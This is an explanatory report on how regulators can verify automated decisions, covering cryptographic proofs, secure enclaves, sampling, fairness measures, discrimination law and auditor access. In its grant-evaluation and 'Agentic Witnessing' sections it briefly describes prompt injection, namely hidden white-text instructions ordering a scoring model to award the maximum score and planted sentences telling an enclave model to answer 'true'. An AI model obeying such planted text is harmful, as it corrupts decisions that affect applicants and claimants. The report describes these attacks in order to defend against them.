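Schnabl and colleagues tried the protocol on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics card. The enclave cost 48 times as much as the graphics card. Their summary says 21.7, but that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from not using a graphics card. Some newer cards support enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expect them to reduce the overhead to about five times. The overhead is much lower for small models. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite earlier tests on image-recognition models in which enclaves took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as ordinary computing.

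### What a full proof costs

Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, a framework that runs existing proof software as part of an audit, and timed it on models of different sizes. Averaged over ten runs, proving one result took 0.6 seconds for the 110-parameter scoring model and 0.7 seconds for a 7,800-parameter network they trained on German credit data. They also ran an image-recognition model once at each of five sizes, from 415,000 to 3.5 million parameters, and each proof took about 7.8 seconds. The time did not increase with model size because the software padded the equations to the same length for all five.

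Proving a result from the smallest model takes over 100,000 times as long as computing it, but the agency could still prove all 100,000 decisions in about 17 hours on one workstation. A newspaper could check the proofs in about four hours, and they would take up 3.3 gigabytes. An agency with a simple score therefore has little reason to choose a weaker method to save computing time, although it would still have to pay specialists to build and maintain the system.

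Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs are the right tool for audits on demand, where someone checks a particular decision, perhaps months later, and does not want to trust a hardware company. For services that produce results continuously, they prefer enclaves or sampling. They also warn that a proof covers only the committed model, while a company could be running a different one in production. The agency's log removes most of this risk, because claimants can compare their decision letters with it.

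Proof software also works with whole numbers, and the rounding needed to convert a model to them can change its results by up to about 0.1 per cent. A claimant who scores 19.99 under the original formula might then reach a cut-off of 20. The agency can solve this by making the whole-number version its official formula and using it for decisions.

Proofs for large language models have become much faster to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took about 13 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Two far faster systems appeared in November 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one that proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model for about 6.4 cents. The other, FlashProve, was built by the AI company Anthropic with university and industry partners. It handles a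 model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens from that model, compared with 14.3 hours for an earlier system, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

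| Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Compared with an ordinary run | Size of proof | Keeps the parameters secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model, 110 parameters (Scaramuzza and colleagues) | One case | 0.6 seconds | Over 100,000 times as long | 33 KB | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B with Sable (Solberg) | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 times as long | 141 MB | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick with FlashProve (Help Net Security) | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds | 72 to 94 times the graphics-card time | 19 MB | Yes |

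If the agency had a 32-billion-parameter model read every claim, at 4,096 tokens each, proofs made with Sable would be affordable for a public agency. They would cost about $6,400, occupy one graphics card for 107 days and fill 14 terabytes.

The proofs' limitations are now a bigger obstacle than their price. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters. The agency would produce five times that many. Sable therefore suits cases where the parameters are public or the auditor is allowed to see them. FlashProve hides the parameters, but it accepts only 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 English words) and does not cover replies that involve random choices. By default, each proof checks a single token.

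Both systems also prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model. On one set of test texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. An agency would have to use the whole-number version for its decisions and test its accuracy separately.

### Checking a random sample

Sampling reduces the work whichever way the agency checks a decision. If a fraction *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is

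1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong (1,000 of the agency's 100,000), the regulator has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one by checking 300. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, 300 checks give only a 26 per cent chance, and the regulator needs about 3,000 for the same 95 per cent chance. The number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. It hardly depends on the number of claims, so 300 checks would work equally well for an agency with ten million.

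If all 300 checks come out right, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong. Several hundred decisions could still be wrong. If one of the 300 is wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 1.6 per cent, and the regulator should draw a larger sample.

Sampling gives an individual little protection. If an official departed from the rule in a single claimant's case, 300 checks would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, and the regulator would have to check 95,000 claims to have a 95 per cent chance. The agency could make up for this by proving any decision that a claimant disputes, which takes less than a second with a small model. But a claimant who was improperly favoured would not dispute the decision, so the regulator can reliably find a single case of favouritism only by checking every decision.

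The agency must commit to all its decisions before anyone draws the sample, or it could correct only the 300 files the regulator will see. The random value used to draw the sample must come from outside the agency, as it does when the agency picks claims for fraud checks. Otherwise the agency could keep redrawing until the sample contained no wrong decisions. With 1,000 wrong decisions and 300 checks, that would take about 20 attempts on average.

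Scaramuzza and colleagues measured how much computing time sampling saves. Proving one case in ten cut the average time per case from 594 milliseconds to 59, and proving one in 100 cut it to 6. They also tried one in 1,000, but their stream of 300 cases was too short to test that rate meaningfully. For the agency, proving 300 decisions instead of 100,000 would cut computing time from 17 hours to three minutes.

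Reviewers can also sample parts of a single computation, which helps when the model is very large. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AFTUNE for customers of cloud companies. The company runs the model at full speed on ordinary hardware and commits to the intermediate results at intervals between the model's layers. Later the customer picks some blocks of layers at random, and an enclave recalculates only those, so it never has to hold the whole model. The check tolerates small rounding differences, though, so an alteration small enough to look like rounding would pass.

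*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a related method with zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a 183-kilobyte proof. The lighter method committed to the whole computation in under 6 milliseconds, then opened 3.4 megabytes of values along one path through the network. Those values include some of the model's parameters, so each check reveals some information that a zero-knowledge proof would hide. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to a model with 70 billion parameters, but its result at that size comes from a single run.

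### Language models that judge documents

Public agencies are beginning to consider language models for work that a formula cannot do, such as assessing grant proposals. A funding agency may want to keep its scoring guide secret so that applicants do not tailor their proposals to it. A rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the approved guide and scored the whole proposal.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a design that tries to make scoring auditable while keeping the model secret, using an enclave. The system hashes the proposal as submitted, then removes everything except the visible text and its section structure, because applicants could hide instructions to the model, such as an order to award the maximum score, in white text or the file's properties. It records anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned text. An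 enclave loaded with the approved model and guide then scores the text and signs a bundle containing the hashes, the score, the attestation and a time stamp from a trusted service. A human panel reads the score and makes the funding decision.

With this bundle, an appeal board can establish that the approved model and guide scored the applicant's own file, and that nobody changed the score afterwards. The board has to trust the chip maker, the service that checks attestations, and whoever keeps the list of approved versions. An independent keeper is preferable, because a funding agency that keeps its own list can approve any version it wants. The cleaning takes place outside the enclave, so the board must repeat it on the original file to check that no page is missing. An official might also score a proposal several times and keep the result they prefer, because a language model can give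 a different answer on each run. Fixing the model's random choices with a seed that nobody controls, as in the agency's random draw, would largely prevent this.

The design dates from April 2026, and nobody has yet measured its speed or cost. It excludes zero-knowledge proofs on the grounds that they are far too slow for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve and Sable have since made that reasoning out of date, although few grant proposals would fit into FlashProve's 1,024 tokens.

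Some questions are too loosely defined for any kind of proof. A regulator might want to know whether officers' notes give real reasons for stopping payments or merely repeat the risk score. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) proposes that a language model inside an enclave read the hidden files and answer the regulator's questions about them. The model can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most two bits, so the answers to 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits.

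That limit protects a long document or a cryptographic key but would not protect a simple formula. Two weights and a cut-off, each below 256, amount to only 24 bits, so a regulator could extract them with 24 yes-or-no questions. The agency would therefore want to approve the questions first, an option Rowstron mentions.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, and each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, the system correctly answered in all 21 cases that the code did not implement it. It was less reliable on matters of opinion. Three of the questions, such as whether the code seemed complete, did not depend on the paper supplied, yet 18 of the 63 answers to them (29 per cent) changed between the two runs. Rowstron puts the figure at less than 20 per cent. The system also rated one project complete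 when a second AI tool, with full access to the code, found that the project's source files were empty skeletons.

The test did not show that the method keeps secrets, because Rowstron only simulated the enclave and the model that read the files ran on Google's servers. A smaller model could run inside a real enclave, but it would probably give worse answers. An enclave also cannot stop an operator from planting a sentence in its own files that tells the model to answer "true". Both sides sign a record of everything the model reads, so a court could find the planted sentence later if somebody suspected it. A regulator who uses this method relies on the model's judgement as well as on the hardware. For now, the answers are good enough to help the regulator decide which files a human examiner should open first.

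### Which evidence to choose

Whichever method an agency uses, a person has to read the formula to check that it is lawful. Once an examiner has the formula and the claims, rerunning all 100,000 takes very little computation. This check is enough if the agency's regulator, claimants and courts all accept the same examiner. If they don't, or if the law prevents any outsider from seeing the data, the agency needs a stronger method. In every case, it needs the commitments and the log so that everyone checks the same formula and decisions.

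| Situation | Reasonable choice | Whom or what the reviewer must trust | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is public and simple, like a benefit calculation | Publish the code and let claimants recalculate their own cases | Nobody, for their own case | Other people's claims |
| All sides accept one examiner, who may lawfully see the files | The examiner reruns every decision | The examiner | Everything, except from the examiner |
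| The public distrusts any examiner, and the model is small | A zero-knowledge proof for every decision | The cryptography and the checking software | The formula and the claims |
| A claimant disputes one decision made with a secret formula | A zero-knowledge proof of that decision | The cryptography and the checking software | The formula |
| A regulator wants to know that errors are rare | 300 to 3,000 random checks by an examiner or by proof | The source of the random draw, and the examiner if there is one | Everything outside the sample, and with zero-knowledge proofs the sample too |
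| A large model and the regulator's test cases must both stay secret | An enclave on a neutral company's premises | The chip maker, the host and whoever read the program | The model and the test cases |
| A large language model has public parameters | A proof that is not zero-knowledge, such as Sable's | The cryptography and the checking software | Nothing, from whoever checks the proof |
| The question needs judgement, such as whether an officer's reasons were real | A human examiner, perhaps with a language model in an enclave to select files | The examiner | Everything, except from the examiner |

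## Measuring discrimination and error for a regulator

An examiner who reruns all 100,000 claims can confirm that the agency applied its committed formula to every one, but must also compare groups to learn whether the formula burdens some more than others. Suppose 30,000 of the claimants belong to ethnic group A and 70,000 to group B, and the agency checked 780 people from group A and 1,220 from group B. A regulator can calculate several measures from these counts, and some make the agency look much better than others.

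### Gaps, ratios and calibration

The *demographic-parity gap* is the difference between the shares of two groups that get a particular outcome. The agency checked 2.6 per cent of group A and 1.74 per cent of group B, so the gap is 0.86 percentage points.

The *selection-rate ratio* is the lower of two groups' selection rates divided by the higher. American employment regulators use it in the "four-fifths rule". If an employer hires 30 per cent of male applicants and 21 per cent of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7, below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of hiring software in New York City, a ratio below 0.8 creates a presumption that discrimination may be occurring and warrants investigation, but the threshold is a rule of thumb, not a law.

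The agency's ratio depends on which outcome is counted. The ratio for being checked is 1.74 / 2.6, or 0.67, well below four-fifths. But the rule normally compares how often people get an outcome they want, which here is not being checked. The agency did not check 97.4 per cent of group A and 98.26 per cent of group B, which gives a ratio of 0.99. The first ratio is more useful here, because people in group A were 49 per cent more likely to face a check that could stop their payments for weeks. An operator would probably prefer the second, so the regulator should choose the outcome before anyone sees the figures.

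*Calibration error* measures how far predicted risks differ from what actually happened. It requires the agency to convert its score into a predicted chance of fraud. An auditor sorts the claims into bands by predicted chance and computes

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*f*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|,

where *N* is the number of claims, *n*ᵢ the number in band *i*, *f*ᵢ the share of those that proved fraudulent and *p*ᵢ their average predicted chance. Suppose the agency predicted a 26 per cent chance of fraud for each of the 1,600 claims that the score picked, and inspectors found fraud in 414 of them, or 25.9 per cent. The calibration error is only 0.1 points. But inspectors may have found fraud in 20 per cent of the picks from group A and 30 per cent of those from group B. The score then overstated group A's risk by 6 points and understated group B's by 4, and the two errors cancelled out in the total.

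| Measure | The agency's figure | Legal question it helps to answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic-parity gap | 0.86 points | Did the two groups fare differently? | Whether the agency had a good reason |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.67 for being checked | Is the difference large enough to investigate? | Whether the difference is unlawful |
| Calibration error, all claims picked by score | 0.1 points | Is the score "a reliable method of selection"? | Whether it is equally reliable for both groups |
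| Calibration error, each group separately | 6 points for A, 4 points for B | Does the score exaggerate one group's risk? | Whether anyone intended this, and whether the law forbids it |

The regulator should also separate the people selected by the score from those selected by the random draw. The draw ignores ethnic origin, so it would be expected to pick about 119 people from group A and 281 from group B. That leaves 661 and 939 selected by the score, or 2.2 per cent of group A and 1.34 per cent of group B. The ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.61 because the random draw had partly hidden the score's effect.

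The draw also provides the only fair comparison of how common fraud is in the two groups, because it selects people regardless of their score. One year of data is too little for this comparison. If inspectors found fraud in 5 per cent of the random checks in each group, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −4.7 to 4.7 percentage points. Pooling five years would narrow it to about 2 points either way.

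This comparison matters because an agency with a large gap will probably argue that fraud is more common in group A. If that is true, even a well-calibrated score will usually pick more people from group A. The agency could close the gap by setting a higher cut-off for group A, but that would treat people differently because of their ethnic origin, which the benefits act forbids. It may be impossible to satisfy a regulator who demands both good calibration and no gap.

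### How many claims the regulator needs

With the full log, the regulator knows the year's gap exactly. The remaining uncertainty is whether a selection process unrelated to ethnic origin could have produced it by luck. The *standard error* measures how much a gap typically varies by chance:

√(0.026 × 0.974 / 30,000 + 0.0174 × 0.9826 / 70,000) ≈ 0.10 points.

The gap is about eight times as large as this. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in a trillion years of claims, so something associated with ethnic origin affected the selection. It could be a seemingly neutral input, such as recent address changes.

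Suppose the agency gives the regulator only a random 5 per cent of the log, and the rates are the same as in the full log: 39 checks among 1,500 people in group A, and 61 among 3,500 in group B. The standard error is about 4.5 times as large, at 0.47 points, and the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −0.06 to 1.77 points. Because the interval includes zero, the agency could truthfully report that it had found no statistically significant difference.

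A few hundred random checks can show that wrong decisions are rare, but measuring a gap between groups takes far more. A random sample of 300 claims would include about six that the agency had checked. The regulator would need about 12,000 claims for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this gap from zero, and about 19,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

If the regulator already knows that 30 per cent of all claimants belong to group A, it needs to look up the ethnic origin of only the 2,000 checked claimants. Group A makes up 39 per cent of them, nearly nine standard errors above its share of all claimants.

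Someone must know each person's group to do any of these calculations, even if the scoring formula must not use it. A national statistics office could hold that information, match it with the claim numbers and return only totals. American regulators may soon have less of this information. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, proposed to stop collecting its EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other organisations count workers by race and sex (EEOC 2026, *Federal Register*).

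In a very large sample, even a tiny gap between groups can be statistically significant. With ten million claims, a gap of 0.02 percentage points would be significant, although it would affect only one person in 5,000. A significance test therefore cannot replace a limit on the size of the gap, and someone with legal authority has to set that limit.

### Proving a gap without showing the records

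An operator can combine such a measurement with a zero-knowledge proof. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) consider a bank that wants to convince its supervisor that a lending model is fair without handing over the model or its customers' records. They start from SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter on the risks of using models, and a matching bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

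Uddin and colleagues turned the guidance into nine controls and stated each one formally. For fair lending, for example, the gap in approval rates must not exceed a limit *c*. The other controls cover calibration, performance against a benchmark, behaviour under stress, changes in the data over time, independent validation, documentation, the power to challenge a model, and data cleaning. The team built and tested proofs only for fair lending and calibration, and also applied the data-cleaning rule. The other six controls remain proposals. For independent validation, a proof could at most show that a particular person signed, and the team suspects that validators who sign without real scrutiny are the main way bank oversight fails.

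They tested the two proofs on American mortgage applications from 2022. After filtering, they had 409,905 applications that ended in a loan or a refusal. They trained a simple model on income, loan amount, and the ratios of debt to income and loan to property value. They set aside 102,477 applications and measured how often the model approved the white and nonwhite applicants among them. Because the model was their own, the results don't show how any bank behaved.

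The first attempt used 64 random records, only 12 of them from nonwhite applicants, and its estimate of the gap was very inaccurate. Uddin and colleagues then matched each group's share of the sample to its share of the applications, and increased the sample to 32,768 records. Adding up so many results in a single proof produced numbers too large for the proof software to handle, and at 8,192 records the answer was already off by 98 per cent on average. Adding the numbers in pairs instead gave exact results on 64 records, but the software could not finish preparing this method for larger samples within the minutes allowed.

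Dividing the sample into 32 batches of 1,024 solved this. For each batch, the bank proves the counts for each group, and anyone can add up the 32 sets of counts and calculate the gap. Each proof took just under four seconds to make, or about two minutes for all 32, and checking all of them took less than two seconds. The proofs took up about 25 megabytes. The calibration proofs took 14.7 seconds each, or about eight minutes in total.

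The proved gap was 6.24 points, compared with 6.53 points for all 102,477 applications. The 0.29-point difference is within the range that sampling would produce. The proofs gave a calibration error of 0.3336, while an ordinary calculation on the same records gave 0.3340.

The calibration figure is doubtful. In each band, Uddin and colleagues compare the predicted probabilities with the number of correct predictions, which works only if the probability is the model's confidence in its own answer rather than the chance of approval. If a model gives 1,000 applicants a 10 per cent chance of approval and lenders approve 100 of them, the model is perfectly calibrated. But it predicted 1,000 refusals and was right 900 times, so the formula would compare 900 with 100 and give an error of 0.8. The proofs are still valid, because they cover only the arithmetic.

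### A bad record and a cleaning rule

During the fair-lending test, one of the 32 batches repeatedly failed to finish, even with five minutes instead of the usual four seconds. Uddin and colleagues traced the failure to a single application whose ratio of loan to property value was about 2,932 standard deviations from the average. That ratio was probably a placeholder code for a missing value. When they removed the application, the stalled step finished in a fifth of a second.

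They published a rule that moves any value below the lowest 0.5 per cent or above the highest 0.5 per cent of the training data to the nearer cutoff, and applies to all records. All 32 proofs then succeeded. They chose this over deleting the awkward record because a bank that may drop awkward records can also drop unfavourable ones.

The rule also reduced the gap across all 102,477 applications from 9.11 to 6.53 points. Uddin and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the one bad record, but that record was among the applications they set aside for testing, and one application in 102,477 cannot change the approval rates that much. The rule must have reduced the gap by changing other extreme values. The reduction of 2.6 points is about nine times the sampling error in their final result. With a limit of 8 points, the model would have failed before the cleaning and passed after it.

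An operator who can choose the cleaning rule after seeing the data can therefore influence the measured discrimination without invalidating any proof. Because publishing the rule does not prevent this, the regulator should approve it before the measurement and ask for the gap with and without it. Uddin and colleagues have put off testing how much their results depend on the exact boundaries.

### From a proved figure to a decision

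Even an accurate proof of the gap in a sample leaves the regulator to decide whether the gap among all applicants exceeds the limit. Uddin and colleagues propose flagging a model if the sample gap is greater than

*c* + 1.645 × the standard error.

If the true gap is exactly *c*, this rule wrongly flags the model about 5 per cent of the time. They simulated the rule 5,000 times for each of many combinations of sample size and true gap. With a limit of 5 points and about 19 per cent of applicants in the smaller group, it flagged models this often:

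| Records in the sample | True gap of 7 points | True gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13% | 34% |
| 8,192 | 41% | 97% |
| 32,768 | 89% | 100% |

Their own model fails a 5-point limit. With 32,768 records, the rule flags any gap above about 5.9 points, and the model's proved gap was 6.24 points. With 8,192 records, the threshold would have been about 7.2 points, and the model would have passed with the same gap.

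This link between the proof and the decision is the most useful part of the study for a regulator, but the rule rewards operators for providing little data. A regulator can reverse the burden by clearing a model only if the upper figure, the sample gap plus 1.645 standard errors, is below the limit. Suppose the limit for the benefits agency is 1.5 points. The original rule would not flag the agency's model on the 5 per cent sample. The reversed rule would not clear it on that sample, where the upper figure is 1.62 points, but would clear it on the full log, where the figure is 1.03 points.

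Neither rule helps if the limit is too loose. Uddin and colleagues warn that a loose limit gives "cryptographically-verified false assurance". A limit of 5 points may suit mortgages, where lenders approve most applications, but the benefits agency checks only 2 per cent of its claimants, so it could check group A at three times the rate of group B and stay within the limit.

The method is also not yet ready for use in a bank. The proof software rejected models made of many decision trees, which lenders commonly use. The test selected its sample using a fixed text string instead of an unpredictable public value, and it did not commit the bank to the full set of records before sampling.

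### Whether the law still asks for these figures

SR 11-7 was no longer in force when the study appeared in August 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April, and the OCC withdrew its 2011 bulletin the same day. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The guidance still recommends comparing a model's predictions with outcomes, so a calibration proof remains relevant, but a bank has less reason to pay for one.

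The fair-lending control has lost more of its legal basis. American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of their group, from *disparate impact*, harming one group more through a practice that looks neutral. A demographic-parity gap, here a gap in approval rates, is evidence mainly of disparate impact and provides little direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule removed disparate impact from the bureau's equal-credit regulation on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

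Lenders still have reason to measure the gap. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that they remain liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. It is also unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the credit law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

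Federal and state rules on employment discrimination are also diverging. The federal commission plans to withdraw its part of the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, though it had not issued one by July, according to the National Law Review. New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025. An employer there can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related, that the business needs it, and that no less discriminatory practice would do (National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). In Illinois, employers have been liable since January 2026 for using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and they may not use postcodes as a substitute for a protected characteristic (National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026)).

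If the benefits agency were a federally funded American state agency, it would also have to consider a December 2025 Justice Department rule that ended disparate-impact liability for recipients of federal money. A court ruling on that rule would not change the size of the agency's 0.86-point gap, but whether the gap is unlawful depends on the jurisdiction, the statute and the agency's reasons for using the score.

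### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require companies to publish measurements of this kind. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The audit reports an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate or scoring rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a bad result.

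For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, only 14 had published an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so results may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

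An outsider who finds no audit from an employer cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no duty to publish one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance." The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

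The published impact ratios are weak evidence about hiring software in general, because employers can keep bad results private. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a related interview study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for audits and then kept them private. One employer had removed a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Employers have a legal motive to withhold a low ratio, because it can help someone sue them for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation.

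The reports also left out 20 per cent of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. City rules allow auditors to omit a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because small numbers give unreliable ratios. But a percentage is a poor test of reliability. A group of 1,500 among the benefits agency's 100,000 claimants would fall below the limit, yet if the agency checked 4 per cent of that group and 2 per cent of everyone else, the gap would be about four standard errors. Setting the limit as a number of people instead would exclude fewer groups that an auditor could measure well.

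In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The review found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. All 32 companies had published something, so the count excludes any that illegally published nothing.

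The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but received very few. Candidates cannot complain about software if they do not know it rejected them, and those who do know may not get through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 per cent never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread violations, although it was unlikely to have found such evidence with so few complaints and such weak checks.

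Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

The benefits agency's regulator can avoid several of New York's problems. It can decide itself which systems the law covers, keep a public list of them, and require each operator to file its results, good or bad. An operator on the list that files nothing is clearly in breach.

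### Tying the audit to the system in use

The model an auditor tests may differ from the one that makes the decisions. New York's rules do little to prevent this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they let auditors decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's model. Employers may also pool their data with other customers of the same vendor, so an audit may mostly describe other companies' applicants.

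A commitment ties the audit to particular decisions. In the report, the benefits agency's auditor identifies the commitment *A* to the formula and cut-off, the root of the log that holds the audited claims, the data-cleaning rule, and the program that calculated the gap. Because the proof or attestation for each decision refers to a policy commitment, anyone can count the decisions made under each version of the formula. The log might show 58,000 claims decided under the audited formula and 42,000 under its successor. The regulator can then require a new audit, or forbid the agency to use a new formula until it has been audited.

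Uddin and colleagues tested part of this idea. They trained a second version of their mortgage model and checked the first version's proofs with the second version's verification key. The software correctly rejected them. But their system builds the model into the keys and has no separate commitment to it. A supervisor can therefore confirm that some model produced the stated gap, but cannot compare that model with one the bank discloses or uses elsewhere. In the agency's design, the proof of the gap and the proofs of individual decisions would all refer to the same *A*.

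The commitment has to include the cut-off because the same model can give very different ratios at different cut-offs. Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants from 0 to 100. At a cut-off of 50, it might pass 60 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.9. At a cut-off of 80, it might pass 10 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.7. An employer that uses the higher cut-off should not be able to rely on an audit of the lower one.

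Even an unchanged formula can produce a different gap when the claimants change. If a large factory closes and thousands of people from group A apply with payslips missing, the formula may pick many more of them than it did during the audit. The regulator should repeat the measurement on new entries in the log. Once a quarter would be often enough for the agency, because with 25,000 claims in a quarter, a gap of 0.86 points would be about four standard errors from zero.

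## Giving regulators and auditors access to the system

To repeat that measurement every quarter, the regulator needs the new log entries, the program that calculates the gap, and someone at the agency who will answer questions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats access as separate from verification, which means confirming a claim about a system. It also warns that broad access may conflict with security, so a law or contract has to settle how much access an examiner gets.

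### Five levels of access

| Level | What the benefits agency provides | A question the examiner can answer | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Manuals, test reports and supplier contracts | Did the agency look for known problems before it started? | Trade secrets, and weaknesses described in the reports |
| Queries | A way to submit invented claims and see the results | Does the result change if only the postcode changes? | The secret formula, which enough answers can reveal |
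| Records and data | The log, the case files and the inspectors' findings | How often was the agency wrong, and about whom? | Claimants' privacy |
| Code or model internals | The formula and its software, or a model's parameters | Does any part of the rule single out one person? | The whole formula, if a copy leaks |
| Presence | A desk, a staff account and freedom to talk to employees | Do officers follow the manual? | All of the above, and the examiner's independence |

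Documents are the easiest level of access to provide, but the operator wrote them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had cut from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. With material like this, an examiner can judge whether the operator's conclusions follow from its evidence, but usually not whether the evidence is true.

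Test claims can reveal more about the formula than operators may expect. If the agency's score is a weighted sum of thirty inputs and the examiner sees the score for each invented claim, thirty test claims are enough to learn every weight, because each can set one input to 1 and the others to 0. Learning the weights takes more test claims if the examiner sees only whether the system picks each one, because each answer reveals at most one bit. A regulator who permits thousands of test claims should therefore impose the same confidentiality rules as for the formula itself.

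Access at one level does not always include access at the levels below it. An examiner who has the log but not the formula can measure the gap between groups A and B but may be unable to explain it. An examiner who has the formula but not the log knows which facts raise the score but not how many people in each group those facts apply to.

An examiner inside the organisation can learn things that nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Working there can also expose practical weaknesses. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But an examiner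 who works with the same people for years may become reluctant to embarrass them, so a regulator should rotate its examiners.

### What the law grants

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act lets market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its supplier used to train, validate and test it. The access is limited to what their work requires and, where appropriate, includes remote access through a programming interface.

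The conditions for source code are stricter. The authority must give reasons, and it must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the checks it can make with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Suppliers therefore don't have to hand over code when a simple test would do. But if a formula added 50 points for one person's combination of postcode and birth month, tests would almost certainly miss it. An authority that suspected such a rule would have to argue early that testing was insufficient.

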